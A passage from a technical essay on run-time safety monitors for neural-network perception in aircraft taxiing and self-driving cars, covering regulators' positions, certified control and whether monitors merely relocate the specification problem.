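Monitoring only the aircraft's position also caused needless stops, because the monitor had to trigger when the GPS reading reached 4 m. Checking the steering command as well avoids them. While the network's error is within 1 m and the aircraft is in its 5 m band, the reading minus 0.5y never exceeds 4 m in either direction, well inside the limit of 7 m. With brakes that need three steps, the limit falls to 3 m, and needless stops can occur only when the aircraft is more than 3 m from the centreline. Those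 brakes made the network practically unusable under the position-only monitor.

Monitoring the network itself makes most sense when no second sensor is available, but the coverage rule is also hardest to satisfy then, because the monitor has nothing independent to compare with the estimate.

### Where the regulators stand

ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active. However, compliance with an industry standard is not regulatory approval. An authority has to accept the standard as a means of compliance, a recognised way of showing that a design meets a regulation.

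The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has not accepted F3269 as a standard means of compliance for normal-category aeroplanes, the class that includes most small private aircraft. The FAA's *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026), in effect since 18 November 2026, does not include F3269, even conditionally. It does include some conditional entries, such as ASTM's standard for electric propulsion, which the FAA does not accept universally but applicants may propose project by project. The list applies only to traditional designs, so a novel design would need separate evaluation even under the listed standards. Applicants can still propose an unlisted means of compliance, and the FAA then decides whether to accept it. The list does not determine whether F3269 is acceptable for unmanned aircraft, which ASTM mainly had in mind when it wrote the standard.

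FAA staff have nevertheless worked on the standard. One of them, Mike Vukas, contributed the example of the machine-learning autopilot. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes how the agency intends to develop assurance methods, and the FAA's *AI Work Progress in Air Safety* (2024) lists its guiding principles, which include using existing regulation as far as possible, proceeding in small steps and drawing on industry standards.

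Two recent FAA reports treat the problem as unsolved. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) assessed run-time assurance and other techniques in work done from 2021 to 2024. It recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research, particularly on real-time monitoring and human-AI interaction.

In the second report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (July 2026), Paul, Prince and colleagues at GE study a hypothetical system much like TaxiNet. After touchdown, neural networks use images from three cameras to estimate the aircraft's heading and its sideways distance from the runway centreline, and the autopilot uses these estimates to steer. The researchers assume that the system needs level A.

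Paul and colleagues build an argument about the network itself instead of relying only on containment. The argument must establish three "overarching properties": that the specification captures what the system should do, that the system meets the specification, and that anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm. They report that the FAA and NASA are considering these properties as a basis for approving software that existing standards cannot handle, but state that their report is not FAA policy.

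In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to design systems that can monitor whether inputs stay within the range and distribution for which the applicant has established the network's performance. The system should also monitor whether its outputs stay within specified limits. The input check is a form of out-of-distribution detection, so it would not catch confident errors on familiar images. The concept paper is guidance and is not binding.

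The European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart, SAE International, have not yet finished their joint standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning. They set up a joint committee in 2019, according to their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The standard, which will carry both of those numbers, covers the development and assurance of these systems, so it could supply some of the assurance objectives for the network that Brat and Pai want developers to meet. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The target for the supporting information and worked use cases is the end of June 2027.

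## Whether a monitor only relocates the specification problem

Designers have to state what the monitor must detect, whichever standard an authority accepts. They add a monitor because nobody can specify, in terms of pixels, what the network should report. A sceptic can object that the monitor needs the same missing specification, so adding it only moves the problem.

### The argument and its proponents

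In full, the argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can specify correct perception over images, which would mean stating for every image what the network should report.
2. The monitor has no access to the true state during operation.
3. It therefore tests a substitute for the perception error, such as the familiarity of an activation pattern.
4. The claim that silence implies a small error is itself a statement about images, and nobody has proved it.

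If all four are true, the system's safety still depends on an unproved statement about images, and the monitor has only replaced one such statement with another.

Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020), in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, come close to this argument. They consider a monitor that evaluates a planned action several steps ahead and so needs its own model of the surroundings. If conventional software can build a good enough model, they ask, why can't the main system use it too? If the conventional model is too crude, the monitor will raise false alarms. If the monitor uses machine learning instead, its designers face the original assurance problem again. A second learned system would also receive less development and testing than the main one, so it would probably be less trustworthy.

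In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) say that a monitor for a self-driving car should be verifiable (small enough for formal verification), tolerant (intervening only when necessary) and sensitive (preventing accidents across a wide range of typical conditions). They argue that a conventional monitor cannot have all three properties. Automatic emergency braking is simple but may act too late to prevent a collision. A monitor that uses the car's full perception system can be both tolerant and sensitive, but is probably too complex to verify. One that never lets the car move is easy to verify and prevents every collision, but is not tolerant.

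They also explain why older safety designs avoided this difficulty. The Boeing 777 runs a complex flight controller alongside a simpler one based on the control laws of the 747. That arrangement works when the controller is the hardest part to get right. Both controllers receive sensor data that other software has already interpreted, so the safety case depends on that interpretation being correct. In a self-driving car, the neural network produces the interpretation.

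Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, add that many out-of-distribution detectors are themselves built with machine learning. They argue that because such a detector checks another component, it must be developed even more rigorously than the network.

### How well the premises hold

Neural perception lacks only part of its specification. A perception contract already states which estimates are acceptable at each true offset, but engineers lack a formula that gives the true offset for each image.

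The part of the specification that developers can write is useful. *Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* reports that the assumptions extracted for a taxiing system were small and understandable, even for a perception network with a large range of outputs. Developers can use these assumptions for training, testing and monitoring, and can estimate how often the network would violate them. Jha and colleagues further reduce what developers must specify by allowing a model of the world to be "safely approximate". Any action that is safe in the model must be safe in reality, but some actions that are safe in reality may be unsafe in the model.

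The premise about the true state also holds, but monitors can compensate with indirect evidence. In their tutorial, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan list four sources: redundant sensors, knowledge of the domain such as the laws of motion, consistency over time, and the network's internal decision mechanism. Only the last is specific to neural networks, so the first three can also reveal errors in conventional perception software.

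Each kind of evidence requires a different unproved statement:

| What the monitor tests | What must be true if silence is to imply safety | Is this a claim about images? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity of the activation pattern | every image with a familiar pattern gives a small enough error | yes |
| Agreement with a conventional line detector on the same camera | the stripe it finds is the centreline | yes |
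| Change between successive estimates | every excessive error appears as a sudden jump | yes, about sequences of images |
| Agreement with a separate position sensor | the sensor stays within its stated accuracy | no |
| The aircraft's measured position on the pavement | the sensor stays within its accuracy and the fallback works | no |

The sceptic's last premise is therefore true of the first three monitors and false of the other two. All five depend on some assumption, but engineers can test a position sensor against surveyed points and know what tends to disturb it, which is the kind of evidence F3269's coverage rule requires. Nobody has a comparable way to test a claim about every image with a familiar pattern.

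The error rates that Păsăreanu and colleagues report for TaxiNet show how badly a claim of this kind can fail. When the aircraft was in one of the off-centre ranges, TaxiNet placed it in the central range on 55.6% of the images that their activation-based guard accepted and in the correct range on only 43.9%.

A separate sensor is a good answer to the sceptic only if its data need little interpretation. Jha and colleagues describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and its lidar 0.4 seconds later. But the software that interpreted the sensor data kept changing its classification of her, between vehicle, bicycle, other and unknown. It disregarded her earlier movements after each change, so it never correctly predicted where she was going.

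A monitor with its own sensor can still fail from the same cause as the network. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which is about learned models that predict how an environment will change, therefore recommends stating the independence assumptions explicitly and testing what happens when a handover fails.

A monitor that checks the vehicle's behaviour does not have to judge images, but it can miss useful context. In an example from Jha and colleagues, a car steers well clear of a cyclist, and a lane-keeping monitor steers it back towards the cyclist. They still endorse simple, independent monitors for last-second protection and for checking operating conditions. These tasks differ from the main system's, so conventional software may be adequate for them even if it could not drive the car. This partly answers their own question of why the main system could not use the monitor's software.

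### When checking is easier than estimating

Checking an answer can also take much less work than finding it. To find the prime factors of 8,633, one might have to try many divisions, but a single multiplication confirms that they are 89 and 97. Jackson and colleagues use the same difference in an architecture they call certified control:

1. The lidar signs its readings cryptographically, so the main controller cannot alter them unnoticed.
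2. The controller proposes an action, such as driving on at the current speed. It uses any algorithm it likes, including a neural network, to select readings that show the path is clear up to a certain distance.
3. The monitor checks the signatures, and checks that the selected points cover the path densely enough and lie beyond that distance.
4. If the certificate passes, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the monitor blocks it or substitutes a safer one.

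Snow illustrates the advantage. A simple monitor might count nearby reflections and stop the car when the count exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is low, snowflakes stop the car on an empty road, but if it is high, the monitor may miss a motorcycle, which reflects only a small share of the beams. Adding software to filter out snow would help but make the monitor harder to verify. In certified control, the controller does the filtering by selecting beams that passed between the flakes. If it selects badly, the certificate fails and the car slows down needlessly.

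The monitor's specification is now geometric, covering how many points there are, how far apart they are and how far away. The monitor program is also much smaller than a perception system, which matters because formal verification takes a lot of work. Jackson and colleagues cite an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines that needed 200,000 lines of hand-written proof and 25 to 30 person-years.

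The safety case still depends on the sensors being trustworthy. The method also depends on how much can be inferred from a reading. A lidar beam that returns from 40 m away is physical evidence that nothing blocked it, but a camera image offers no such evidence about a taxiway centreline. The controller could submit a signed image with the supposed position of the line, and the monitor could check for a straight, bright stripe there, but a seam in the tarmac might also pass. Jackson and colleagues describe certificates for lane-following but formally verified only the lidar version.

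Checking is easier than estimating when the raw data directly support the claim. But when the claim depends on what an image means, the monitor has to interpret the image, just as the perception network does.

### What a sound approval implies

Jha and colleagues' question about conventional software can be asked more generally about information. Let I be the trusted information available at some moment, such as a GPS reading, and let X(I) be the set of true states consistent with it. An action is safe in a given state if it keeps the system inside its invariant under every permitted disturbance. A monitor is sound if it never approves an action that is unsafe in the true state.

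1. Suppose a sound monitor uses only I to decide whether to approve a proposed action u, and approves it.
2. Its verdict depends only on I and u, so it would approve u in every state in X(I).
3. Because the monitor is sound, u must be safe in every one of those states.
4. A controller that receives only I could therefore have chosen u, without the network.

The controller would not even need a method of its own. It could propose one action after another until the monitor approved one.

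In the taxiing example, let a second sensor be accurate to within s metres, and let its reading be r. The true offset lies between r − s and r + s. A steering movement of u metres towards the centreline is safe if it leaves the aircraft within 3 m of the line before the gust, which can add 2 m. To be safe at every possible offset, u has to satisfy

r + s − 3 ≤ u ≤ r − s + 3

Some value of u satisfies this only if s is at most 3 m. Whenever s is that small, u = r satisfies it, so the controller can simply steer back by the whole reading. The aircraft then ends up at most s + 2 metres from the centreline, which is within the 5 m band. (Near the edge of the band, a cruder sensor can suffice for both purposes, because the invariant rules out some of the offsets.)

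So a sensor that is good enough to approve any estimate is also good enough to steer by. A useful monitor needs a better sensor than a safe controller, because the monitor has to approve the range of commands an accurate network might produce, while the controller has to find only one safe command. With the 3 m sensor from the earlier calculation, the monitor could approve only one command, so it would reject almost all of the network's outputs.

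### What the network still contributes

A controller that uses the network may steer more precisely than one that uses the sensor. Suppose the sensor is accurate to 1 m, the network is usually accurate to 0.2 m, and each controller corrects for the full offset it receives. The monitor can approve any command within 2 m of the sensor's reading, so it never interrupts the network when the network is accurate.

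| Design | Usual limit on the offset | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Steer by the sensor alone | 3 m | 3 m |
| Steer by the network, with the sensor as monitor | 2.2 m | 5 m |

Adding the network improves typical performance but weakens the guarantee, because the monitor also has to allow commands that are worse than the sensor's. Safety depends entirely on the sensor. Cofer's presentation of the Collins taxiing demonstration describes a similar division, with the network responsible for performance during normal operation. Three of the demonstration's monitors estimate the same distance as the network, so Jha and colleagues' question applies to it directly.

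The network contributes more when the trusted sensor is too crude for the task but good enough for stopping in time. Suppose a detector responds whenever the aircraft is more than 5 m from the centreline, but doesn't indicate the side or the distance. With the clipped estimates and one-step brakes of the earlier example, the aircraft can recover from any single bad command given within 5 m of the centreline. The monitor can therefore approve every command until the detector responds.

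By the derivation, a controller with only this detector can also be safe. It can go straight ahead and brake when the detector responds, but gusts could force it to stop after three steps. The network lets the aircraft reach the terminal instead of soon stopping safely on the taxiway. This is the most attractive use of a sound monitor, because the design needs no trusted sensor that could do the network's job.

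A network can also save computing time. The derivation shows that a safe action exists and that trusted information is enough to identify it, but it does not show that a simple program can find that action quickly. In certified control, a controller could in principle try every selection of lidar points until the monitor accepted one, but this would take too long for a car at a junction.

### When the monitor's claim is only probabilistic

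The derivation requires the monitor to be sound and to use trusted information, and neither is true of an activation-pattern monitor. It may approve an action that is safe in most of the states consistent with its evidence but dangerous in the rest. There may be no simpler controller that can match it, because the camera image contains information that the trusted sensors lack.

Such a monitor can catch some of the network's errors even if its sensor is too inaccurate to steer the aircraft safely. Suppose the sensor is accurate to 4 m. If it reads zero, the aircraft may be up to 4 m to either side, and no command is safe at every possible offset. A sound monitor that used only the sensor to check commands would have to reject them all. But if the network reports 6 m, its error must exceed the 1 m bound. If the network breaks that bound on one image in 1,000, and comparison with the sensor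 catches half of those errors, an undetected error occurs on one image in 2,000.

A claim about frequencies also avoids the need to specify correct perception over all images. Cheng, Wu and colleagues say that the set of inputs a detector accepts should lie within two other sets, the inputs in the intended operating domain and the inputs for which the network's prediction is certain. Developers don't need a formula for the boundary of either of those two sets. They can sample inputs, have people judge each one, and look for accepted inputs that should have been rejected. To judge certainty, Cheng, Wu and colleagues propose checking the network's outputs on copies of an image with small random changes, because a network's own confidence score can be too high.

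They suggest it may be enough to show that the network's error rate is below a target on accepted inputs. By the same rule as for miss rates, 2,995 independent accepted images with no excessive errors would support a rate below 0.1%. Accepted images are far easier to collect than violations, but the test measures the network and the monitor together. A network that exceeds its error bound on one image in 2,000 meets the 0.1% target even if its monitor never raises an alarm.

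Statistical evidence can also omit whole kinds of failure. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues that better calibration cannot recover a hazard that the model does not represent. If a taxiing model assigns probabilities only to different offsets from the centreline, recalibrating it cannot add the possibility that the stripe in view is not the centreline.

Uncertainty estimates also have this limit. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) points out that they are also model outputs, so they may be wrong on inputs to which the model does not generalise.

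### Data from outside the operating domain

Safety claims apply within a stated operating domain, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes out-of-distribution detection as a way to recognise when a system leaves that domain. Developers who test a monitor only on images from inside the domain can count its false alarms, but they cannot tell whether it detects departures. If the domain excludes snow, for example, they also need to test the monitor on images of snowy taxiways.

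Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan end their tutorial with this point. They argue that the field lacks a rigorous method for designing and validating monitors, and that the availability of data from outside the operating domain is important. They criticise their own test of a digit classifier for using clothing as the only kind of unfamiliar image. A monitor that rejects a picture of a shoe might still accept a badly smudged digit.

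The specification problem remains here in a different form, because nobody can list everything outside the domain. Cheng, Wu and colleagues suggest collecting examples from real use. A manufacturer could first sell the sensors as part of a driver-assistance system, which owners use in all reasonable conditions, and record data over a long period, such as a year. It could then upgrade the cars to autonomous driving in a restricted domain and test the monitor on everything recorded outside that domain. An aircraft maker could do something similar with cameras that record while pilots taxi. The recordings would cover common conditions well but rare ones badly.

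Whether a limit on the domain is practical also depends on which sensor checks it. If the domain is the city of Munich, an image-based detector is unlikely to distinguish its streets from those of other German cities. Cheng, Wu and colleagues therefore recommend defining the domain by attributes such as the weather or the features of pedestrians. A GPS receiver, however, could easily check the city limits.

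### Monitors derived from proof obligations

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, the 2026 research agenda, treats a monitor as the run-time counterpart of design-time obligations rather than as an independent anomaly detector. Each condition the monitor checks should be traceable to a specific contract or assumption in the safety argument. On this view, a monitor is meant to move obligations from design time to run time, and the objection that it merely relocates the specification problem applies only if it cannot check those obligations.

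A monitor often can't check a bound on perception error directly. The agenda acknowledges that some verified properties depend on hidden physical states or on information that is unavailable in operation, and this bound is one of them because it depends on the true offset. The monitor then has to work with the representations that the system provides, and it is only as valid as they are. If the system's description of a scene omits a pedestrian, later reasoning can follow correctly from that description and still reach a false conclusion about the street. The agenda also treats alarm thresholds calibrated by testing as empirical evidence, not as formal guarantees.

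Other obligations are easier to check. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* lists four run-time checks: whether observations are recent, whether the model applies, whether evidence supports the stated risk bounds, and whether the backup is feasible. The first and last don't require judging what an image shows. A clock can show that the image is too old, and brake sensors can help establish whether the aircraft can still stop.

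The first research challenge in the 2026 agenda is the shortage of precise specifications. The agenda proposes that foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) draft candidate specifications from regulations, accident reports and engineering documents, which would then be accepted or rejected through formal checks, tests and human review. Such a model could turn "stay on the taxiway" into a limit on the offset, or propose a perception contract for a solver to check. This would save work on the part of the specification that engineers can already write, but it would not supply the missing formula from images to true offsets, because no regulation or accident report contains one.

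The agenda's proposed interfaces would address that gap more directly. Each value a perception component reports would carry its uncertainty, its origin and the conditions under which it is valid. For example, TaxiNet's estimate might come with the range of light levels in which developers had measured its error, and a light sensor could check whether the current level is in that range. The monitor would then be testing a stated condition with a trusted instrument, but the link between that condition and the size of the error would still come from measurements on sampled images.
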